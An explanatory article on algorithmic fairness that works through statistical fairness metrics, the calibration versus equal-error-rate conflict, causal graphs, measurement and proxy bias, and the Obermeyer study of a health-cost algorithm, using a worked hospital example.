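# What statistical and similarity-based fairness metrics miss: measurement bias, proxy bias and causal audits

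## Decision systems, fairness metrics and causal graphs

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how decisions based on statistical predictions treat different groups of people. Lenders use such predictions to approve or refuse loans, and some American courts use a predicted risk of rearrest when deciding bail, parole or sentences. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics, which are tests that a decision system can pass or fail. Most compare how often each group gets the favourable decision, or how often the system makes mistakes about each group. Others check that similar people get similar decisions.

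Both kinds of metric rely on the recorded data being accurate. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients has no direct record of sickness, so it uses a stand-in such as past admissions or spending. If that stand-in is less accurate for one group than for another, a metric calculated from it can make a system look fair even though it treats that group badly. Measurement bias is this kind of error in a recorded variable, and proxy bias is unfairness that comes from using one variable in place of another. Causal analysis starts from explicit assumptions about how the data arose, and can sometimes detect biases that the metrics miss.

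### The parts of a decision system

Suppose a hospital has an extra-care programme in which nurses phone patients between appointments and arrange early visits. The programme has too few places for every patient, so the hospital uses a statistical model to choose among them. The model's inputs X are facts about each patient, such as age, diagnoses and past visits. The protected attribute A is the characteristic on which discrimination is at issue, such as race or sex; here it is either 0 or 1. The model was trained to predict the recorded outcome Y, which is 1 if a patient had an emergency admission within the year and 0 otherwise. From X, the model computes a score R, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. The hospital sets a threshold t. Patients with a score above t get a place (the decision D = 1), and the rest do not (D = 0).

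The hospital wants to know how much care each patient will need. Need is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, and its value for a patient is the true outcome, Y*. Emergency admission stands in for need. The statistical metrics use only recorded variables, so none of them includes Y*.

### Five statistical metrics

The hospital tests its model on 200 patients, 100 from each group, using records from the year before the programme began, because the extra care might itself prevent admissions. For simplicity, the model gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5, so it selects the patients who score 0.6.

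| | Selected (R = 0.6) | Not selected (R = 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, admitted (Y = 1) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Group 0, not admitted (Y = 0) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Group 1, admitted (Y = 1) | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Group 1, not admitted (Y = 0) | 10 | 60 | 70 |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, compares the share of each group that the system selects:

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1)

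The model selects 50 of 100 patients in group 0 and 25 of 100 in group 1, so it fails the test. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this test ignores the outcome. A hospital could pass by choosing patients carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. A model that predicted every admission correctly would select 40 patients from group 0 and 30 from group 1, so it would fail.

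Hardt and his co-authors proposed two criteria that a perfect predictor always meets. Equal opportunity compares the groups' true positive rates, the share selected among people who had the outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

In the table that is 30 of 40, or 75%, against 15 of 30, or 50%. Equalized odds is stricter. It keeps that condition and adds that the false positive rates, the shares selected among people who did not have the outcome, must match too:

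P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

The false positive rates are 20 of 60 (33%) and 10 of 70 (14%), so the model fails on both counts. Since the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, equalized odds means that each type of error is equally frequent across groups. Which error is more harmful depends on the decision. A patient wrongly classed as negative loses a place in the programme, whereas a defendant wrongly classed as positive can lose their liberty.

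Predictive parity turns the condition round. It starts from the people selected and compares how many of them had the outcome, a share known as the positive predictive value:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1)

Here the model passes, with 30 of 50 in group 0 and 15 of 25 in group 1, both 60%.

Calibration within groups applies to the score itself, and compares each score with the frequency of the outcome among the people in each group who received it:

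P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and both groups a

Of the patients who scored 0.6, 60% in each group were later admitted. Of those who scored 0.2, 10 of 50 in one group and 15 of 75 in the other were admitted, which is 20% in each, so the model also passes the calibration test. Calibration and predictive parity coincide in this table only because the score takes two values. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because people above the threshold in one group may score just above it while those in the other score far above it.

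All five metrics depend only on the joint distribution of the outcome Y, the group and the prediction. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious. An outsider can run them without seeing the inputs or the inside of the model, which companies often don't reveal. But the metrics can't account for how Y was recorded.

### The conflict between calibration and equal error rates

The hospital's model passes two of the five tests and fails the other three. The best-known dispute in the field arose from the same split in the results for COMPAS, a score sold by the company Northpointe that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, and both claims were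 numerically correct.

When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs (their base rates) and prediction is imperfect, calibration and equal error rates generally cannot both hold. Chouldechova shows why with one equation that any yes-or-no prediction must satisfy. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates:

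FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different p, at least one of the error rates has to differ. In ProPublica's Florida data on defendants scored in 2013 and 2014, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The groups can still have one error rate in common. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal opportunity and predictive parity are compatible if the false positive rates may differ. If the true positive rate in the hospital's group 1 rises to 75% while its PPV stays at 60%, the equation gives a false positive rate of 21%, still below the 33% in group 0.

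Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a version for scores. In place of equal error rates they require that people with the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and likewise people without it. Call these averages y and x. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who had the outcome. For the hospital's two groups that gives

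60x + 40y = 40 and 70x + 30y = 30

and the only solution is x = 0, y = 1, a model that is never wrong. With equal base rates the two equations would be the same line, and many solutions would exist. Equal base rates and perfect prediction are the only exceptions, and Kleinberg and his co-authors show that approximate fairness on all the conditions requires coming close to one or the other. Later work treats the result as settled; Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, start from it and study relaxed versions of the two criteria.

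The theorems apply only when both criteria are imposed on the same output. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) instead require the score to be calibrated and the decision made by thresholding it to have equal error rates. This is possible when the inputs are informative enough for the chosen threshold, and they built such a score for the COMPAS data. However, the predictive values then differ between groups, and some decisions differ from the most accurate ones. This approach would not help the hospital as long as its score has only two values, because the score and the decision then carry the same information.

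This conflict is separate from measurement bias and proxy bias. Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about the process that produced the labels, so their theorem would hold even if the hospital could record Y* without error. Resolving the conflict also would not correct a faulty label. Chouldechova names faulty labels as a key limitation of the COMPAS analysis, because the outcome of interest is reoffending but the data include only the offences that came to light. According to the FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the chance of getting caught differs between groups, every rate in the dispute could be misleading, including the base rates on which the theorem depends.

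### Three families of metric

*Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Ferrer, van Nuenen et al., 2020), a survey of the field, sorts fairness metrics into statistical, similarity-based and causal ones. The five above are statistical. Similarity-based metrics test whether people who are similar on a chosen measure receive similar decisions. Causal metrics, such as counterfactual and path-specific fairness, use a diagram of which variables affect which to test whether the protected attribute influences the decision.

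### Causal graphs, structural equations and the do-operator

That diagram is a causal graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another represents the assumption that the first directly influences the second. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, formally defines the model behind the graph. It consists of background variables U, which represent outside influences, the variables of interest, and a function for each variable of interest. Each function determines its variable's value from that variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from U. These functions are called structural equations. They work in one direction only, like assignments in a computer program, so they are usually written with := instead of an equals sign.

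Three variables are enough to show what the equations add to a table of frequencies. Let Z = 1 if a patient has a serious chronic illness, V = 1 if the patient visits the clinic often, and Y = 1, as before, if the patient has an emergency admission. Illness leads to visits and to admissions, and visits have no effect on admissions, so the graph is V ← Z → Y. Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each patient:

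- Z := 1 if U₁ < 0.2, otherwise 0
- V := 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0
- Y := 1 if U₃ < 0.1 + 0.4Z, otherwise 0

In a population of 1,000, about 200 patients are ill. Of these, 160 visit often, as do 160 of the 800 who are not ill. Half of the ill patients and a tenth of the others have an emergency admission, regardless of how often they visit. Among the 320 frequent visitors, 80 + 16 = 96 have an emergency admission, so P(Y = 1 | V = 1) is 30%. Among patients who seldom visit, it is about 12%.

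Suppose the hospital makes everyone visit often. In the model, this replaces the equation for V with V := 1 and leaves the other two equations unchanged. On the graph, it removes the arrow into V. Admissions now number 100 among the ill and 80 among the rest, or 18% of the whole population. Pearl writes this quantity as P(Y = 1 | do(V = 1)), where the do-operator marks a value set from outside. *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) also distinguishes a value forced by an intervention from one that an analyst merely observes. Setting V = 0 also gives 18%, so changing how often people visit does not prevent admissions, even though visits predict them well.

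The gap between 30% and 18% is confounding, and it comes from the common cause Z. If the hospital has recorded Z, it can work out the effect of the intervention without carrying it out, by taking the admission rate of frequent visitors separately among the ill and the well and weighting each by that group's share of the population:

P(Y = 1 | do(V = 1)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | V = 1, Z = z) × P(Z = z) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18

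where the sum runs over z = 0 and z = 1. A causal quantity is identifiable when, as here, the assumptions and the distribution of the recorded variables together fix its value. Without records of Z, and with no further assumptions, the hospital could not tell how much of the difference between 30% and 12% was due to the visits.

Adjusting for a variable is sometimes a mistake. Suppose group 1 lives further from the clinic, and that distance keeps people from visiting, so that A → distance → V. Distance is then a mediator, a step between cause and effect. Comparing the two groups' visits at equal distances removes a real influence of A, even though the same calculation removed confounding in the earlier example. Whether to adjust depends on the causal graph, which someone has to supply. Ferrer and colleagues consider this the main limit of causal metrics, because the relations between attributes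 are often too complex or too little known to draw a valid graph.

A graph can, however, include a variable that nobody recorded. The hospital can draw an arrow from its patients' true need Y* to emergency admission Y, and consider whether another arrow runs directly from A to Y. There would be one if patients in one group were less likely to reach an emergency department than patients in another group with the same need.

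## What measurement bias and proxy bias are

The direct arrow from A to Y in the hospital's graph represents measurement bias. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, give the general definition, which comes from research on psychological tests: a recorded variable is biased when its relationship to the unobserved quantity varies between populations. For the hospital, Y measures Y* without bias if

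P(Y = y | Y* = y*, A = 0) = P(Y = y | Y* = y*, A = 1), for every y and y*

Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. It has the same form as equalized odds, with the record in place of the decision and the true outcome in place of the record. The hospital can calculate equalized odds from its files, but it can't check measurement invariance because nobody recorded the true outcome, Y*. Researchers often substitute a second recorded measure for Y*, but Millsap and Meredith conclude that such studies cannot, in general, establish whether a measure is biased.

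### Random, equal and differential error

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses height to illustrate different kinds of error. With random error, repeated readings from a ruler scatter around a person's true height, and their average converges to it. If the ruler added two centimetres to every reading, averaging would not remove the error, but the difference between men's and women's average heights would still be correct. A study the paper cites found that men exaggerate their height on dating websites more often than women do, and by more, so the recorded difference between the sexes is too large. Error that varies between groups is called differential error, and it violates measurement invariance.

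The same distinction applies to yes-or-no records. Suppose that only patients who need extra care ever have an emergency admission, and that 80% of them do, whatever their group. If 50 of 100 patients in group 0 need care and 40 of 100 in group 1, the hospital records 40 and 32 admissions. The gap has shrunk from 10 patients to 8, but it still has the right direction. More generally, let s be the share of people in need who get a positive record, f the share of everyone else who does, and p₀ and p₁ the true rates of need in the two groups. If s and f are the same in both groups, the recorded gap is

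(s − f) × (p₀ − p₁)

As long as s is larger than f, equal error can shrink a real gap but cannot reverse it or create one. Similarly, according to EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, misclassifying people's exposure to a hazard at the same rate among the sick and the healthy usually biases the estimated effect towards zero.

Differential error has no such limit. Suppose 50 patients in each group need care, but those in group 1 live further from the hospital. If 80% of these patients in group 0 have an emergency admission and only 60% in group 1 do, the hospital's test data will show 40 admissions for group 0 and 30 for group 1. The data will not show whether the gap comes from need or from access. Differential error is the most damaging kind for statistical metrics because they compare groups, and it can create, hide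 or reverse a difference between them.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites work showing that a model trained on error-prone labels can become systematically biased even when the individual errors are unsystematic. An unbiased measure can also lead to decisions with unequal error rates, so unequal error rates alone do not prove that a measure is biased. *Measurement invariance versus selection invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) considers two groups with different averages on the underlying quantity but the same spread. Selection with an unbiased test then generally gives a higher true positive rate in the group with the higher average, and a higher true negative rate in the other. *Measurement invariance, selection invariance, and fair selection revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2023) corrects and generalises this result.

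Measurement bias is also a matter of degree. Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, discusses five analyses of the Mini-Mental State Examination, a test of cognitive functioning, in English and Spanish speakers. All five found bias in the same four of the test's 21 items. Three, including naming the season, were easier for English speakers. The fourth, repeating "no ifs, ands, or buts", was easier in its Spanish translation. The biases almost cancelled out across the whole test, so removing the four items might have made the total score more biased. Borsboom expects a large enough sample to reveal some bias in practically every item of every test. Whether the bias matters depends on its size and on how the scores are used, and a test used to make decisions about individuals must meet a higher standard.

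### Construct, observed and decision spaces

Measurement error can affect a system's inputs as well as its outcome. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes the route from person to decision as a series of mappings between three spaces. Each space is a set of points, and the distance between two points represents how different two people or two decisions are.

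The main example Friedler and colleagues give is a college that wants to admit students with potential, which it takes to include grit, or perseverance towards a goal. The construct space contains the applicants as they really are, placed close together if they are alike in the qualities that matter for admission. Nobody can observe grit directly, so the college uses a questionnaire. The observed space contains the questionnaire scores, school grades and test results. The decision space contains the possible decisions, such as admit and reject. An algorithm maps the observed space to the decision space. Friedler and colleagues define the mapping from the construct space to the decision space as fair if applicants who are close in the first are also close in the second.

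We can use the distances to measure how much a mapping distorts the differences between people. Suppose two equally gritty applicants from the same group usually score within two points of each other, while two equally gritty applicants from different groups score about ten points apart. The questionnaire then distorts comparisons between groups more than comparisons within them. Friedler and colleagues measure this with group skew, the ratio of between-group to within-group distortion. They call high skew between the construct and observed spaces structural bias, and high skew between the observed and decision spaces direct discrimination. Their example of structural bias is research showing that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance test, function differently for African American students. A college that ranked applicants strictly by SAT score would add no skew, but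 its ranking would keep any skew already in the scores.

Nobody can observe the construct space, so any estimate of structural bias depends on an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two opposing assumptions, which they call worldviews.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long had methods for measuring things they cannot observe, and Jacobs and Wallach propose applying these methods to decision systems. They start with a measurement model, a statistical model that links an unobservable construct, such as socioeconomic status, to observable facts. The simplest way to measure socioeconomic status is to use income, which assumes that the two are equivalent and that the income records are correct. Both assumptions can fail. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated benefit claimants' monthly income from the wages they received within a one-month window. Someone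 paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree when the construct has not changed. Many American school districts rate teachers with value-added models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. But a measurement can be repeatable and wrong every time, so it has to be valid as well. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, of which content, convergent and discriminant validity are especially useful for finding a bad proxy.

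A measure has content validity if it covers all of the construct it is meant to measure and nothing else. Income, as a measure of socioeconomic status, leaves out wealth, education and occupation, so it understates the status of a rich artist who earns little. Emergency admissions, as a measure of illness, leave out patients whose illness a family doctor manages and include healthy people who have had accidents.

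Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with established measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher, received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents, which is a reason to doubt the score. But agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other tools that use arrest as a stand-in for offending, because they all share the same flaw. Similarly, the hospital could compare its model with one that predicts ambulance journeys. If distance kept group 1 from using either service, both models would underestimate the same patients and appear to confirm each other.

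Discriminant validity means that a measure does not capture some other construct by mistake. A questionnaire for depression should not mainly detect anxiety, although the two often occur together. How strongly a measure should correlate with another construct depends on how closely the two constructs are related. Jacobs and Wallach would distrust a measure of socioeconomic status that was perfectly correlated with gender, or one that was uncorrelated with race in the United States.

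*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test. The auditor names one or more outcomes that a model may predict, such as college grades, and one that it must not, such as an applicant's race. The test recalibrates the model's scores for each outcome and compares the prediction errors. A model passes if it predicts every permitted outcome significantly better than the forbidden one. In an admissions example, the model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race. A failure is inconclusive because the test can miss discriminant validity that exists. The test is practical because it doesn't require Y*, but for the same reason, a pass doesn't show that grades reflect potential equally well in both groups.

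### Three places where a proxy enters

A proxy is a variable that someone uses in place of another, or that carries information about another. It can enter a decision system through the outcome, the inputs or the group labels.

An outcome proxy stands in for the true outcome. Emergency admissions can stand in for health need, for example, as health costs did in a widely studied American algorithm. Coston gives the example of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to detect welfare fraud but used any inaccuracy in a claim as its outcome, and so counted honest mistakes as fraud. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) note in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that in medical data an untested patient may carry the same negative label as a healthy one. If doctors test one group less often, that group will look healthier than it is. Some outcome proxies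 are easier to replace than others. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts true criminal behaviour, which nobody can fully observe, with health needs, which a hospital could assess in detail if it overcame the practical barriers.

An input proxy carries information about the protected attribute. In a segregated city, a person's postcode is a good clue to their race, so a model can partly reconstruct race even if its developers remove race from the inputs. Proxy bias can occur without measurement bias, since the postcode may be recorded correctly.

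A group proxy is an auditor's guess at someone's protected attribute, A, so a wrong guess is a measurement error in A. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes emerging American insurance rules that let companies without data on their customers' race infer it by accepted statistical methods.

One variable can play several roles. An insurer might use postcodes to set prices, and an auditor might use the same postcodes to guess customers' race. An auditor can tell the roles apart by keeping the trained model fixed and changing the variable for one person in one role at a time. If the person's score can change, the variable is an input. If the score stays the same but a correct decision becomes an error, or the reverse, the variable is the outcome. If the score and the decision's correctness stay the same but the audit counts the person in a different group,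 the variable is the group label. An outcome proxy also affects scores, because the model learned from it during training. Correcting the proxy therefore means retraining the model as well as recalculating its error rates.

### Rival definitions of proxy discrimination

Lawyers, regulators and computer scientists use the term proxy discrimination mainly for input proxies, but disagree about what it means. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) finds definitions based on statistical dependence, on causal effect and on intention.

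A motor insurer that sets prices by postcode is a hard case for all of them. Suppose it serves two districts with equal numbers of drivers. Group 1 makes up 80% of drivers in Northside and 20% in Southside. The insurer has no data on group membership. It sees that 18% of Northside drivers make a claim each year, compared with 12% in Southside, and charges Northside more. At least two explanations fit those figures:

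| Annual claim rate | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous roads: group 0 | 18% | 12% |
| Dangerous roads: group 1 | 18% | 12% |
| Group difference: group 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Group difference: group 1 | 20% | 20% |

If Northside's roads are dangerous, living there raises any driver's risk. If instead the groups differ in risk, Northside has more claims only because more members of group 1 live there, and living there doesn't affect anyone's risk.

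On the simplest statistical definition, a variable is a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute. Postcode qualifies under both explanations, but Tschantz objects that nearly everything else would too. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but it predicts sickle-cell anaemia directly, so calling it a proxy for race seems odd. The correlation also depends on the population, and could be strong across the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. Anupam Datta and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, in which the proxy and the attribute must each predict the other. Postcode fails this test if the prediction must be perfect, because postcode and the protected attribute predict each other only 80% of the time in this example, but a relaxed version allows for degrees of accuracy.

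The causal definition that Tschantz takes from Niki Kilbertus and colleagues treats a proxy as something that the protected attribute may influence. Discrimination occurs if setting the proxy to a different value changes the distribution of the prediction:

P(R = r | do(postcode = Northside)) ≠ P(R = r | do(postcode = Southside))

If race affects where people can live, the postcode the insurer uses meets this definition whether or not the roads are dangerous. The definition can also miss cases. Tschantz imagines an employer who avoids people with high healthcare costs by hiring only those willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both this willingness and low healthcare costs, but neither causes the other, so the causal definition does not count either as a proxy for the other.

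A definition based on intention is much narrower. In March 2021 a committee of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organisation of American state lawmakers, defined proxy discrimination as the intentional substitution of a neutral factor for race or another listed attribute in order to discriminate (NCOIL, 2021). This would cover the insurer only if it had chosen postcodes for that purpose, not if its algorithm had picked out Northside because doing so improved accuracy. NCOIL's resolution of July 2021 records that the executive committee also adopted the definition. Meeting materials from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2021) set NCOIL's wording beside two competing definitions, a statistical one from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and one based on correlation from the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group. *Proxy Discrimination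 After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that when a variable both serves a lawful purpose and stands in for race, intent is usually irrelevant, and the test should be whether another method would serve the purpose with less discrimination, for example by pricing the roads that a driver uses.

None of these definitions distinguishes dangerous roads from a group difference. A definition from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz does, because it depends on why the variable is useful. Buchanan, Foggan and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage Issues from HAL*, explain that a practice counts as proxy discrimination when its usefulness derives at least partly from its disproportionate effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Under the dangerous-roads explanation, postcode is useful because of the roads, whereas under the other explanation it is useful only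 because of its link to group membership.

An auditor can check this with a regression that estimates the effect of postcode on claims with and without group membership in the model. After group membership is included, the six-point difference between districts remains if the roads are dangerous and falls to zero if the groups differ. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a similar test in Colorado's insurance regulation and traces the logic to a 2007 FTC study of credit-based insurance scores. But Tschantz points out that when two variables predict the outcome equally well, some regression techniques divide the effect between them and others assign it to one almost arbitrarily. The auditor also has to know or guess each driver's group, and the claims records may contain differential error, for instance if one group reports minor accidents more often.

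Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is clearly correct, and that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. Researchers continue to propose new definitions. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) gives a logical one, in which whether a variable is a proxy depends on the context and on background knowledge about which combinations of attributes real people have.

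### Disputed constructs

Measurement bias is defined relative to Y*, so someone has to decide what Y* is. Friedler and colleagues describe three colleges: one wants the applicants with the highest achievement at admission, another wants those with the greatest innate potential, whatever their schooling, and the third wants admissions to equalise opportunity between social classes. Suppose well-funded schools teach their pupils more, and an exam accurately records what each applicant has learned. The exam is then an unbiased measure of achievement but a biased measure of innate potential. More exam data would not settle which of these a college ought to measure.

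Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs essentially contested, meaning that people understand them in several, sometimes conflicting, ways. They ask designers to state which understanding they have adopted, but do not require everyone to agree on one before measuring. They regard fairness itself as essentially contested. On their account, ProPublica and Northpointe were disagreeing about values when they argued over which error statistics COMPAS should equalise.

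Testing a measure's validity does not settle the choice either. Adebamowo and colleagues note that construct validity concerns whether a measure captures its construct, not whether that construct is the ethically appropriate one. The hospital's admission records measure exactly what it wants to predict if its aim is to prevent emergency admissions, but the same records may be biased if its aim is to help the patients with the greatest need. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an ethnographic study of data science work in which Passi and Barocas found that organisations often make such choices by judgement and negotiation.

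Even a perfectly accurate record of what people have agreed to measure can still reflect past injustice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) therefore models historical bias, which affects the real outcome, separately from measurement bias, which affects only the record of it. Suppose past discrimination has left one group with fewer savings, so more of its members default on loans. A lender that recorded every default correctly would still find a higher default rate in that group. Someone who considers it unfair to refuse those loans is objecting to basing loans on default risk, and more accurate records would not resolve that objection.

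## Statistical metrics computed on a biased outcome

Suppose the hospital wants its extra-care programme to go to the patients who need it most, but still uses emergency admissions as the label. As before, distance keeps some patients in group 1 from the emergency department, so the label is biased against them. All five statistical metrics can then show parity even if the hospital turns away most of the group 1 patients who need the programme.

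### Two groups with identical records

The hospital audits 2,000 patients, 1,000 from each group. The two groups have identical records, so one table describes both:

| Each group | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled in need (Y = 1) | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Labelled not in need (Y = 0) | 60 | 540 | 600 |

In each group, the model selects 380 of 1,000 patients, or 38%. It selects 80% of the patients labelled in need and 10% of the others, and 84% of the patients it selects are labelled in need. If the score is 0.84 for the patients selected and 0.13 for the rest, it is also calibrated within both groups. Every statistical metric therefore shows parity, as would any other oblivious test.

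In group 0, the label is right for every patient. In group 1, 800 patients need care, but only half of them had an emergency admission. The other 400 are among the 600 patients labelled not in need. If the model selects these 400 at the same 10% rate as everyone else with that label, it selects 40 of them. With the 320 it selects from the correctly labelled half, the programme reaches 360 of the 800 patients in need, a true positive rate of 45%, compared with 80% in group 0.

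| Measured against true need | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in need | 400 | 800 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 95% |
| Share in need among patients not selected | 13% | 71% |

The positive predictive value is higher in group 1 only because most of that group needs care. The harm is clearer in the last row, where a patient with the low score has a 13% chance of needing care in group 0 and a 71% chance in group 1, although the score is perfectly calibrated against the label.

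The difference between the recorded and the true rate follows a simple formula. As before, let s be the share of people in need who get a positive record. Let q be the selection rate among people in need whose need went unrecorded. If nobody gets a positive record without being in need, then

true TPR = s × recorded TPR + (1 − s) × q

For group 1 this gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. The exact value of q has little effect here, because the model selected only 60 patients labelled not in need. Even if all 60 were in need, the true rate would be 47.5%. The result depends heavily on s, and the audit table contains no information about it.

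A biased label can also make a fair system look unfair. Suppose the hospital buys a better model, which selects 80% of patients in need and 10% of the others in both groups, whether or not their need was recorded. Nothing changes in group 0. In group 1, the model now selects 640 of the 800 patients in need and 20 of the 200 others. Half of those 640 patients had no admission, so the auditor counts them as false positives. The false positive rate for group 1 is therefore 340 of 600, or 57%, against 10% for group 0. The positive predictive value is 320 of 660, or 48%, against 84%. The selection rates are 66% for group 1 and 38% for group 0. Of the five metrics, only equal opportunity still shows parity. An auditor who trusted the label would approve the first model and reject the second.

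### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

A similar problem occurred in a real programme. American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for care management, which gives them dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, *Science*, 2019) studied one widely used commercial algorithm. The main sample came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black (11,929 patient-years) and 43,539 who identified as white (88,080 patient-years), all of whom had insurance.

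The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment. For others above the 55th percentile, the system prompted their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them. The stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict total medical costs. This was a common choice. Sicker patients generally cost more, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs.

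Obermeyer and colleagues first checked whether the scores were calibrated to the label, cost. Because cost is an amount rather than a yes-or-no outcome, they compared the average costs of Black and white patients with the same score. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor with only the cost data would have found little sign of bias.

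They then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on clinical trials and long-term studies that the paper cites, the gaps in blood pressure and blood sugar imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

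Both results are possible because the same illness led to less spending on Black patients. On average, they cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more spending on emergency care and dialysis. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the cause, a model that predicted costs accurately would underestimate the needs of Black patients.

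To estimate how many places this gap affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without it. They compared the white patient just above the enrolment threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Among those who qualified automatically, the share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

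They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table shows what each model's highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for in data held back from training:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
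| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients was almost twice as high in the group selected by predicted illness as in the group selected by predicted cost. A developer comparing the models' accuracy might see little reason to prefer one, because all three predicted each other's outcomes reasonably well.

Doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

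The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The developer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

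The number of chronic conditions also includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94). If doctors missed more of Black patients' illnesses, the true gap in health was larger than the study found. The study also assumes, as the health system does, that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. If that is wrong, even an accurate measure of need could be the wrong label.

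### Experiments that add bias to the label

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the cost label because the hospital also had detailed health data. Auditors often have only one label. To study that situation, researchers have taken datasets whose labels they treat as correct and corrupted the labels for one group.

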